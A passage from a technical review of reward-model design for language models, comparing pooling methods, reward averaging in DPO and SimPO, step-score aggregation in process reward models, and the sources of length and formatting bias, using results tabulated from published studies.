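| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 86.0 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 66.0 |

Neither last-token nor mean pooling has consistently higher average accuracy. On RM-Bench, last-token pooling is 3.3 points ahead with Phi-3.5-mini, mean pooling is 1.8 points ahead with Qwen3-4B, and with Qwen3-8B the two are level. On JudgeBench they differ by at most 1.7 points, less than the standard error of about 2.6 points for a score on 350 pairs.

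The Hard column shows larger differences. RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three of them are Hard, because the correct answer has the simpler style:

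- correct and concise against incorrect and detailed;
- correct and concise against incorrect, detailed and formatted;
- correct and detailed against incorrect, detailed and formatted.

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, and the styles match in the three Normal ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three groups, so the gap between Easy and Hard indicates how much style affects the scores.

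With Qwen3-8B, the gap between Easy and Hard was 58.3 points for last-token pooling and 42.4 for mean pooling. Mean pooling scored 8.8 points higher on Hard, 7.1 lower on Easy and 1.7 lower on Normal, so the average did not change. A weaker preference for elaborate style would produce this pattern if the model were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With Qwen3-4B, the gap also shrank, from 58.6 points to 50.1.

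For Phi-3.5-mini, the gap instead grows from 44.4 points with last-token pooling to 50.0 with mean pooling and 71.1 with AdaJudge, even though AdaJudge has the highest average accuracy of the three. Average accuracy can therefore improve while the preference for long or formatted answers gets stronger.

These differences on Hard are too large to come from the choice of test prompts, but they could come from variation between training runs, which can't be judged because Miao and colleagues report one figure per configuration. All nine models score below 50% on Hard, so changing the pooling did not remove the preference for style in any of them.

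It is also unclear whether mean pooling weakened a preference for length or for formatting. Only the first Hard comparison isolates length and only the third isolates formatting, but the published figure combines all three.

The prompt tokens in the mean complicate matters further. If the prompt has P tokens with an average token score of p, and the answer has n tokens with an average of q, a linear scoring layer gives

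r = (P·p + n·q) / (P + n).

The prompt's share of this average shrinks as the answer grows. With P = 100, p = 0 and q = 2, an answer of 100 tokens scores 1 and one of 300 tokens scores 1.5, although the average quality of their tokens is the same. If p were higher than q, the shorter answer would score higher. Including the prompt can therefore bias scores for or against longer answers, which averaging over the answer alone would avoid. No one has measured how much this affected the results above.

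### Mathematics and safety

Miao and colleagues argue that the best pooling method depends on where the evidence is in the text. They say last-token pooling suits mathematics, where the evidence is often concentrated at the end, for example in a wrong final answer, and mean pooling suits safety, where it is spread throughout. Their RM-Bench results for these two subjects can be used to check this claim. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which they kept the refinement blocks and changed only the pooling after them.

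| Base model | Mathematics, last token | Mathematics, mean | Safety, last token | Safety, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53.1 | 48.7 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 61.0 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-4B with refinement | 65.0 | 68.0 | 84.7 | 77.0 |

Only Qwen3-8B matches the explanation in both subjects, and its difference in mathematics is just 0.6 points. Phi-3.5-mini does better with last-token pooling in both. With the refinement blocks, the pattern reverses, and mean pooling scores 3.0 points higher in mathematics but 7.7 points lower in safety.

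The researchers suggest that refinement spreads evidence about reasoning across the sequence, where mean pooling can use it. In support, they found that refinement aligned the differences between chosen and rejected answers more closely with the scoring direction for mean and attention pooling, but not for last-token pooling. This might explain the gain in mathematics, but not why mean pooling fell from 85.8% to 77.0% in safety. The two mean-pooled versions of Qwen3-4B may also average different tokens, because AdaJudge's formula averages only the answer's tokens.

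The router's weights don't settle which pooling method is best either. On average, AdaJudge gave more weight to attention pooling for mathematics and code, more to mean pooling for safety, and little to the last token in any subject. Yet with refinement, last-token pooling alone scored 84.7% in safety, about the same as the full system's 84.5%. The weights also partly reflect the training loss, which penalizes the router for relying too heavily on one kind of pooling. The penalty applies when the entropy of the weights falls below 0.7, roughly the value for an even split between two kinds.

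Combining the three kinds of pooling did little by itself. Without refinement, the combination scored 69.8% on RM-Bench and 62.6% on JudgeBench with Qwen3-4B, compared with 69.4% and 64.0% for plain mean pooling. With refinement, mean pooling alone scored 67.4% on RM-Bench and attention pooling alone scored 69.5%. The full system, which uses refinement and all three kinds of pooling, scored 70.8% but took about 50% longer to train than either simple version.

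### Larger gaps in other studies

The gap between last-token and mean pooling was much wider in *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026), which trained a separate reward model for each user. One task was to pick the headline closest to the one the user had written, from up to 30 generated for a news article. Zhang and He measured closeness with ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences.

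Headlines selected with last-token pooling had an average ROUGE score of 12.46%, compared with 13.58% for headlines picked at random. The result got worse as the number of candidates grew. The full system, which uses mean pooling, closed 49.1% of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice. Zhang and He conclude that a model must combine information from all tokens for this task.

The deficit of 1.1 points is weak evidence of harm, because the score for random choice on this headline task varies from about 12.8% in one of the paper's experiments to about 18.5% in another. "No better than random" is therefore a safer reading than "worse than random". Mean pooling has a large advantage under either reading.

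The safety results of Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, suggest the opposite. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of each layer of Llama-2-7B, rather than fine-tuning a language model to produce scores. They combined the classifiers' results into a score and used it to choose the safest of several answers. They then used two other models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, to measure how many of the chosen answers were unsafe.

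Without any selection, 41.1% of answers were unsafe, averaged over four sets of prompts and both judges. Selection with last-token states lowered this to 25.4%, but selection with states averaged across tokens lowered it only to 39.5%. On Salad-Bench, one of the four sets, averaging raised the unsafe share from 35.2% to 43.4%, according to Llama Guard 2, while last-token states cut it to 17.7%. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. These results suggest that mean pooling does not generally suit safety evidence.

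*You Only Judge Once*, by contrast, reports almost no difference between last-token and mean pooling. Its reward model handles text, images and video, and scores several answers in one pass by placing them one after another in the same sequence. Average accuracy across six benchmarks was 64.8% with the last token of each answer and 64.6% with mean pooling.

The researchers also combined the hidden states of an answer's first and last tokens in three ways. These versions scored between 62.7% and 63.4%. Under causal attention, the state at an answer's first token reflects only the prompt, any earlier answers and that one token, which probably explains why adding it did not help.

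### A bound on sensitivity

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, studied pooling in theory and then tested it on tasks other than reward modeling. Their theory asks how strongly the pooled vector can react to a small change in the input. They take two inputs that differ by at most ε and bound the probability γ that the pooled vectors differ by more than σ. For a text of n tokens, the bounds are

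- mean pooling: γ = K·ε / (σ·√n);
- last-token pooling: γ = K·ε / σ.

K depends on the size of the model and its weights, and grows with n. K is the same for both kinds of pooling, so for a text of 400 tokens the bound for mean pooling is one twentieth of the bound for last-token pooling.

The square root comes from a standard inequality. Suppose the hidden states change by δ_1, …, δ_n, and let D be the total size of the change, the square root of |δ_1|² + … + |δ_n|². Then

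|(δ_1 + … + δ_n) / n| ≤ D / √n.

The two sides are equal when every state changes by the same amount in the same direction. If only k states change, the limit falls to D·√k / n. For a change confined to the last 20 of 400 tokens, the limit is 22% of what it would be for an equally large change spread over all tokens, which agrees with the earlier argument that mean pooling dilutes a late flaw. With last-token pooling, the limit is D wherever the change occurs.

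The theorem does not distinguish early from late tokens. It describes a one-layer model in which every token can attend to every other, whereas most reward models are causal. It also gives only upper limits on sensitivity, and a scoring layer can magnify small differences.

Low sensitivity is also not always desirable in a reward model. In the Schrödinger's cat example, changing one word makes the answer wrong. The score should change a lot in response to that word and hardly at all in response to a harmless synonym, and we can't tell whether it does from a general bound on sensitivity.

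Ennadir and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained only the components after them. The table shows some of their results for the small GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-8B. Sentence similarity is a rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, and the other figures are percentages. The last column shows pooling with one learned, fixed weight for each position. The study's attention pooling is somewhat more complex than the formula above.

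| Task | Model | Last token | Mean | Attention | Learned position weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | GPT-2 | 0.602 | 0.671 | 0.677 | 0.568 |
| Sentence similarity | Llama-3-8B | 0.017 | 0.624 | 0.496 | 0.673 |
| Classifying banking queries | GPT-2 | 45.5 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Classifying banking queries | Llama-3-8B | 45.1 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 88.9 |
| Classifying tweets | GPT-2 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.7 |
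| Classifying tweets | Llama-3-8B | 60.4 | 67.3 | 55.9 | 67.5 |
| Predicting the next token | GPT-2 | 84.6 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Predicting the next token | Llama-3-8B | 90.6 | 56.0 | 11.1 | 87.4 |

Mean pooling is better for judging a text as a whole. Last-token pooling is far better for predicting the next token, which makes sense because pretraining fitted the last state to that prediction. Attention pooling works well with GPT-2 but is erratic with Llama-3-8B, where its accuracy on the banking queries is 51.1% with a standard deviation of 34 points across runs.

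Of the tasks tested, HellaSwag, which involves choosing the right ending for a text, is perhaps the most similar to ranking answers. With Mistral-7B, last-token and mean pooling scored nearly the same on it (0.770 and 0.769). With Llama-3-8B, mean pooling scored 0.734 and last-token pooling 0.678.

The learned position weights differed by task. With Mistral-7B, they were nearly equal across positions for classification and concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction. Hidden states at late positions also contain information about earlier words, so a high weight on those positions does not mean that late words decide the result.

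### Why the results conflict

The four comparisons that involve reward scores differ in several ways at once. The table shows one result from each.

| Task | Training of the base model | Measure | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences, Qwen3-8B | LoRA, 40,500 pairs | Accuracy | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Preferences with images and video | LoRA, 73,000 samples | Accuracy | 64.8% | 64.6% |
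| One user's headlines | LoRA, up to 3,000 samples per user | Share of possible gain | None | 49.1% |
| Safety | None | Unsafe answers chosen | 25.4% | 39.5% |

The gaps between pooling methods are small where the base model was trained on tens of thousands of preference examples, and large where it was trained on few or was frozen. A likely reason is that training can move the relevant information to wherever the scoring layer reads. If that layer reads only the last token, the attention layers can learn to collect evidence there. With little training, the result depends more on where the original language model kept that information.

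This could explain how large the gaps are, but not which pooling method performs better. The language model stayed fixed in both the safety study and *Pool Me Wisely*, yet last-token states performed best in the first and mean pooling performed best on most of the classification tasks in the second.

The labels may account for some of the difference. The headline task's label is a count of shared words, and any word in the headline can add to it, so an average over tokens suits it. But a single passage can make a whole answer unsafe. Under causal attention, the hidden states of the harmless tokens before that passage can't reflect it, so including them in the mean dilutes the signal from the passage.

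Text length and setup also matter. The headlines average 74 characters, so mean pooling dilutes the signal much less than it would in an answer of several hundred tokens. The headline model reads at most 128 tokens, with the candidate headline placed after the article. If the program truncated long inputs from the right, it would remove the headline under either kind of pooling, so truncation alone cannot explain why only last-token pooling failed. Zhang and He also built their system around mean pooling before swapping in last-token pooling, and settings that suit one may not suit the other.

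Researchers could separate these explanations by training reward models with both kinds of pooling on increasing amounts of the same data. If the amount of training explains the gap, the gap should shrink as the data grows.

### Position bias

None of these five studies directly measures whether pooling makes a reward model favor content near the beginning or the end. Miao and colleagues come closest in their reasoning, describing last-token pooling as sensitive to a wrong conclusion but likely to miss earlier flaws. Their experiments change the pooling, but their benchmark results do not show where in an answer the error occurs. Experiments that delete the beginning or end of a text do test position, but they do not vary the pooling.

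A direct test would insert the same wrong sentence at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical answers, then score them with reward models that differ only in pooling. Inserting a harmless sentence of the same length at the same places would show how much of the change comes from the added length or the interruption. Each model's score drops would also have to be divided by the normal spread of its scores, because the models' scales can differ.

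If early errors continue to affect later hidden states, the drop under mean pooling should be smaller the closer the sentence is to the end. For last-token pooling, we can't predict the direction from the architecture alone, because the result depends on what attention has learned to carry to the last token.

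## Adding up or averaging scores along an answer

Some reward models score every token or step of an answer. A program then combines these scores into one, much as pooling combines hidden states. Some programs add or multiply the scores, so the number of tokens or steps directly affects the result.

### The implicit reward as a sum

DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer is under the trained model than under the starting model, multiplied by a constant β. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

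r(x, y) = β · Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ).

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the starting model, and y_<t means the tokens before token t. A term is positive if training made its token more likely and negative if less likely.

The table compares two answers, with β set to 1.

| Average term | Answer A, 100 tokens | Answer B, 300 tokens | Higher sum | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
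| Positive | 0.02 each, sum 2.0 | 0.01 each, sum 3.0 | B | A |
| Negative | −0.02 each, sum −2.0 | −0.01 each, sum −3.0 | A | B |

If two answers have the same average term, summing the terms gives the longer answer a higher score when that average is positive and a lower score when it is negative.

The average term is often negative. All terms are zero when training starts, because the two models are identical. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers generally fell during training. A DPO model that scores answers by adding up these terms may therefore favor short answers.

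Averaging the scores along an answer still leaves some effects of length. If the scores vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the length, while that of their average shrinks by the same factor. In best-of-N sampling among answers of equal quality, long answers would then tend to have the most extreme sums and short answers the most extreme averages.

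A few unusual tokens can also dominate a sum. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that most token terms of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with DPO lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest term in an answer was typically around −10. One such token would lower the sum of either answer in the table by about 10. It would lower the average by about 0.1 in the 100-token answer and 0.03 in the 300-token one, so with averaging, the same outlier lowers a short answer's score more.

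The sum affects training as well as scoring. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, took two sets of 27,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO and tested it on five benchmarks. Training on the first set raised the model's average score from 49.7% to 51.0%. Training on the second lowered it from 49.7% to 40.6%, mostly because the model stopped following formatting instructions.

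The researchers then repeated the training with SamPO, which draws equal numbers of tokens at random from the two answers and adds up only their terms. The average was now 49.7% with the same short-chosen pairs, so most of the damage came from adding up unequal numbers of terms.

### Averaging in SimPO and later methods

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average and dropped the starting model from the formula:

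r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where |y| is the number of tokens. Training also asks the chosen answer to lead by a fixed margin.

Averaging matters more when the score leaves out the starting model. Each term is then a log probability, which can't be positive, so a plain sum falls as an answer gets longer. If the chosen answer is the longer one, training has to inflate its token probabilities to compensate. DPO divides by the starting model's probability, which also falls with length, so much of this effect cancels.

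When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the policy wrote long, repetitive text. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with a reference model's, fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one version of Mistral-7B and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another.

*AlphaDPO* (2024) reports a much smaller loss from dropping averaging. Its SimPO run without averaging reached an adjusted win rate of 30.5% on the second version of Mistral-7B, close to the 32.1% that Meng and colleagues got with averaging. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) prints the same figures, so they probably come from the same runs. The unadjusted win rate was 38.2%, nearly eight points higher than the adjusted one, which suggests that the policy still won partly by writing more.

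DPO can also use an average, dividing its sum of log-ratios by the answer's length. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, compared this version with DPO and SimPO across a wide range of settings. The table shows the average answer length in tokens from their best runs and those of Lu and colleagues, whose averaged version also multiplies the result by the mean length of the two answers.

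| Study | Policy and task | DPO | DPO with averaging | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium, helpfulness and safety | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| Lu and colleagues | Tulu2-13B, general instructions | 372 | 283 | 336 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, general instructions | 422 | – | 375 |
| Lu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, helpfulness and safety | 250 | – | 15 |
| Lu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries | 54 | – | 32 |

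All the averaged methods in the table produced shorter answers than DPO. Meng and colleagues, however, found that answers from their DPO policies were about as long as those from their SimPO policies, or slightly shorter. The effect on length therefore varies with the model, the data and the settings.

Shorter answers were not always better. In the 15-token case, SimPO replied "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred SimPO's answers only 33% of the time, compared with 61% for DPO's.

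*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for such short answers. Language models tend to become more certain as a coherent text continues, so the average log-probability per token is usually lower in short texts. Training that lowers this average for rejected answers can therefore succeed by making poor answers end early, without improving their content. The rejected answers in the training data have fixed lengths, so this effect could appear only in what the policy writes later. *REFA* counters it by penalizing early endings. The argument concerns methods without a starting model, such as SimPO, and may not apply to averaged DPO.

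### Whether averaging improves accuracy

*Tulu 3* (2024) compares several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from a model that averaged 55.7 across the paper's benchmarks. SimPO lowered the average to 52.9 at best, and plain DPO lowered it to 55.2. Averaged DPO ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings. Its best result was the highest of all, but the paper reports six settings for averaged DPO and only one for plain DPO, so the averaged version had more chances to score well.

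Much of that range comes from β. With the other settings fixed, the score rose from 46.8 at β = 2 to 55.7 at β = 15. Dividing by the length makes rewards much smaller, so β has to be larger to have the same effect on the model. For example, with β = 0.1, a 300-token answer averaging 0.01 per token has a summed reward of 0.3. β would have to be 30 to get the same reward from the average.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this correction by multiplying the average by a typical answer length from the training data. When both answers have that length, their rewards differ by the same amount as they would with summing. A comparison that leaves β unchanged would mix the effect of averaging with the effect of a smaller reward, which makes negative results hard to interpret. For example, averaging clearly hurt results on two of the benchmarks in *Token-weighted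 Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which notes that averaging effectively reduces β.

Comparing SimPO with DPO does not isolate the effect of averaging, because SimPO also leaves the starting model out of the score it gives an answer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO had a mean score of 62.4 across eleven benchmarks and DPO had 63.4, with both trained on the same data from the same starting model.

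More recent evidence comes from N-DPO, a method by Im and colleagues that averages the implicit reward and adds a penalty to keep the combined probability of the two answers near its original level. Compared with DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% to 25.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 25.5% for Mistral-7B and from 9.0% to 9.9% for OLMo-7B. Averaging without the penalty did less well, so averaging alone does not account for the whole gain.

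They also used the trained policies as reward models. For Llama, pairwise accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% on UltraFeedback and from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2, but fell from 59.6% to 58.7% on HH-RLHF. All these tests averaged the implicit reward, even for the DPO models, which were trained with a sum, so some of N-DPO's advantage may come from using the same rule in training and scoring.

Developers still use averaged rewards. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of training losses that use them, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses averaged DPO with β = 5, explaining that a summed reward partly reflects length rather than quality. The evidence supports averaging as a reasonable default if β is tuned for it, but doesn't show that it reliably improves accuracy.

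### Implicit and ordinary reward models

An implicit reward can also be less accurate than the score of an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on their summarization pairs, using the same data order and shared settings. DPO's implicit reward had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds.

They suggest three possible reasons. An ordinary reward model's loss applies only to the score at the end token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains β, which they set to 0.05. An ordinary model can also change a score substantially through its scoring layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

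The experiment did not separate these reasons or test an averaged implicit reward. Length differences probably played a limited part, since the chosen and rejected summaries in this data are typically about the same length.

### Combining the scores of steps

The step scores of a process reward model usually lie between 0 and 1. The table applies five ways of combining these scores to three solutions:

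- A has three steps, each scoring 0.90.
- B has ten steps, each scoring 0.95.
- C is like B, except that one step in the middle scores 0.10.

| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 9.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 8.65 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The sum ranks C well above A, despite C's bad step, because every extra step adds a positive number. The usual objective in reinforcement learning also adds up the rewards for all steps, as Pan and colleagues describe, so a policy trained on uncorrected step scores could raise its reward by writing more steps.

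Multiplying has the opposite effect. B has a lower product than A, although each of B's steps scores higher. Multiplying is appropriate if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, because ten steps offer more chances to go wrong. But many process reward models score the whole solution up to the current step, so multiplying their scores counts the same doubt several times. Taking the K-th root of the product, for K steps, removes the direct effect of the number of steps and gives 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B. SimPO's averaging does the same to token probabilities.

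The minimum catches C's bad step, but it is sensitive to scoring errors. If a model wrongly gives 5% of correct steps a very low score, and these errors are independent, the chance that a correct solution contains at least one such score is 14% for three steps and 40% for ten. The mean largely hides the bad step. The last-step score misses it unless the earlier error also lowers the score of the last step. Last-token pooling similarly depends on what attention brings to the final token.

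The rule also determines how truncation changes the overall score. In a causal process reward model, removing the last steps leaves the earlier steps' scores unchanged, so the product and the minimum can only rise or stay the same, while the sum can only fall or stay the same. If truncation removes C's bad step, C's minimum rises from 0.10 to 0.95. A length limit could therefore favor long solutions under one rule and penalize them under another, even with the same reward model.

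Studies of process reward models use different rules to turn step scores into a score for the whole answer. In the deletion experiments on mathematics, Xu and colleagues used the last step's score. Other researchers use the lowest step score, so results from the two groups can differ even if their models score individual steps equally well.

### Longer steps with higher scores

No combining rule can correct a bias already in the step scores. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps of mathematical solutions without changing their meaning or correctness, either by repeating text or by having a language model reword them at greater length. The longer versions consistently got higher scores. Rewording changes style as well as length, so the bias may partly be a preference for more explicit explanations.

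Their correction uses a second model, the bias estimator, to capture the part of the score that depends on length. The corrected score of a step is

r* = σ(b) · (r − c) − α·ℓ,

where r is the original score, b the estimator's output, ℓ the step's length in tokens, and c and α constants. In the full version, the researchers train both models together. The training penalizes correlation between r and length, encourages correlation between b and length, and requires the two outputs together to predict whether a step is correct.

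Zheng and colleagues used the minimum step score to choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each problem in MATH500.

| Version | Problems solved | Average length of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8% | 556 |
| Length penalty α·ℓ only | 44.8% | 495 |
| Estimator and penalty, without joint training | 48.0% | 370 |
| Estimator and joint training, without penalty | 48.2% | 495 |
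| Full correction | 49.2% | 313 |

(A second table in the paper gives 43.2% for the penalty alone, but the average in that row fits 44.8%.)

A simple penalty shortened the chosen solutions without making them more accurate. Adding the estimator and joint training raised accuracy, and the full correction cut length by 44%. The accuracy gain was smaller with other policies. Accuracy on MATH500 with solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B rose only from 37.0% to 37.2%, although the average length fell from 555 to 376. Much of the extra length that the uncorrected model favored therefore did not improve accuracy.

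The penalty applies to the length of each step, not to the number of steps. If a policy splits a 120-token step into four steps of 30 tokens, each one gets a quarter of the original penalty. The minimum rule does not sum these penalties, so a policy trained on the corrected scores could still write long solutions by using many short steps.

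## Where the preference for longer answers comes from

A reward model can score long answers higher because the preferred answers in its training data tended to be longer, or because the software around it handles long texts differently. Either cause makes scores rise with length, so a correlation between score and length doesn't show which one is responsible.

### Observations that would separate the causes

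The table shows what should happen to a length bias under each explanation, if it were the only one at work.

| Change | Bias from preference data | Bias from the length limit | Bias from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the training pairs by length | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Train on labels that favor short answers | Reverses | Stays | Stays |
| Raise the limit until it cuts nothing | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
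| Change the pooling rule | Stays | Stays | Changes |

The causes can combine. For example, pooling might determine how strongly a model learns a skew in its data. Balancing the data would then remove the bias even though pooling had amplified it. An experiment that changes only the data can therefore show that the data matters, but it can't rule out a contribution from the software. For the same reason, there may be no fixed share of the bias due to each cause.

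These tests apply to the scores, not to the length of a policy's answers. Penalties for unfinished answers can make a policy's answers shorter, and the training algorithm can make them longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, describes runs in which answers kept growing after accuracy had stopped improving. Changing how the loss was averaged over tokens fixed the problem without changing the reward.

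### Training on balanced data

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports the best-known experiments on the role of data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by votes) and RLCD (conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions to be less helpful). For each prompt, they sampled eight answers and measured the correlation between length and score, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none.

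They balanced the data by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the chosen answer was the longer one as often as the rejected answer was. Always picking the longer answer would then be right half the time.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
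| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Length correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Length correlation, data with mismatched pairs added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The Stack results are the clearest evidence that the data causes the bias. Balancing the data removed the correlation between length and score, and the model still predicted preferences well above chance. If the length limit or pooling produced the correlation independently of the data, it should have remained after balancing.

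The WebGPT result is weaker evidence, because a model with 52.6% accuracy has learned little about length or anything else. However, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT with a different base model, Vicuna-7B. The correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11, while accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%.

On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the bias, perhaps because it removes length as a clue but leaves features that usually accompany length. If the more helpful answers contain more detail, a model can learn to reward detail from pairs of equal length, and its scores will still rise with length on new answers. Truncation is an unlikely reason, since the answers average only 45 tokens. Singhal and colleagues also found that the pairs on which their models were most confident mostly followed the rule "longer is better", including the pairs that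 the models got wrong. They suspect that a small set of easy examples dominates training.

For the last row of the table, the researchers made a different change to the data. They added pairs that rank a rejected answer above a preferred answer to some other prompt, which teaches the model to check relevance. The correlation fell on all three datasets, and accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. Rejected answers tend to be shorter, so the added pairs probably also offset some of the skew toward longer answers.

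When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, the correlation between length and score was about −0.3, and training a policy with that model did not make answers longer. This fits the training data, since refusals are often both short and harmless. A fixed bonus for length in the software would have made the correlation more positive.

### A reward that measures only length

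The same study also trained policies with a reward that ignores the text:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |,

where L is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Simulated human judges compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy, or the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
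|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gains. The judges' own preference for long answers may explain some of this, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and did no better than the starting model, while the length-only policy won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model forces the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead of repetition.

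This experiment didn't use a learned reward model, so it can't show where such a model's preference for length comes from. It does show that a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned more than length. A separate analysis supports this by comparing answers of similar length before and after ordinary policy training. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure may be higher because answers there were already close to the generation limit and couldn't get much longer.

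### How little biased data is needed

In many preference datasets, the preferred answers tend to be longer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in four of these datasets and found that preferred answers were 13% to 36% longer on average than the others. This was true whether people or GPT-4 had made the choices.

Their main experiment measures how much biased data a reward model needs to learn a preference for formatting. They removed every answer with lists or bold text from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs that differed only in such formatting, with the formatted answer labelled as better. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of the same kind.

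| Biased pairs added | Prefers the answer with lists | Prefers the answer with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The base data came from a set of 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. All runs used the same training recipe with a limit of 3,096 tokens, so the added data must have caused the change. A small skew in the data is therefore enough to create a strong bias. But the software never varied, so the experiment cannot rule out that the software also contributes. A bias toward length might also be harder to teach than one toward lists.

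### Length effects in current reward models

More recent reward models often err in the other direction. *One Bias After Another* tested five models on GSM8K, pairing a wrong solution with either a concise correct solution (171 words on average) or a wordy rewrite of the correct one (477 words). Four are close to the state of the art, and the fifth is an older model built on the encoder DeBERTa. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution, before and after a correction.

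| Reward model | Concise, before | Wordy, before | Concise, after | Wordy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when their lengths were similar, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that was the long one. The other four models' accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. The researchers attribute this drop to developers overcorrecting for length bias when they curated the training data.

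The four newer models show that reading the score at the last token doesn't necessarily make a reward model favor long answers. The comparison with DeBERTa is less informative because DeBERTa also differs in architecture, size and training data. The length limit also matters because a typical wordy solution, at 477 words, usually exceeds 512 tokens, and a program with that limit would cut off its end.

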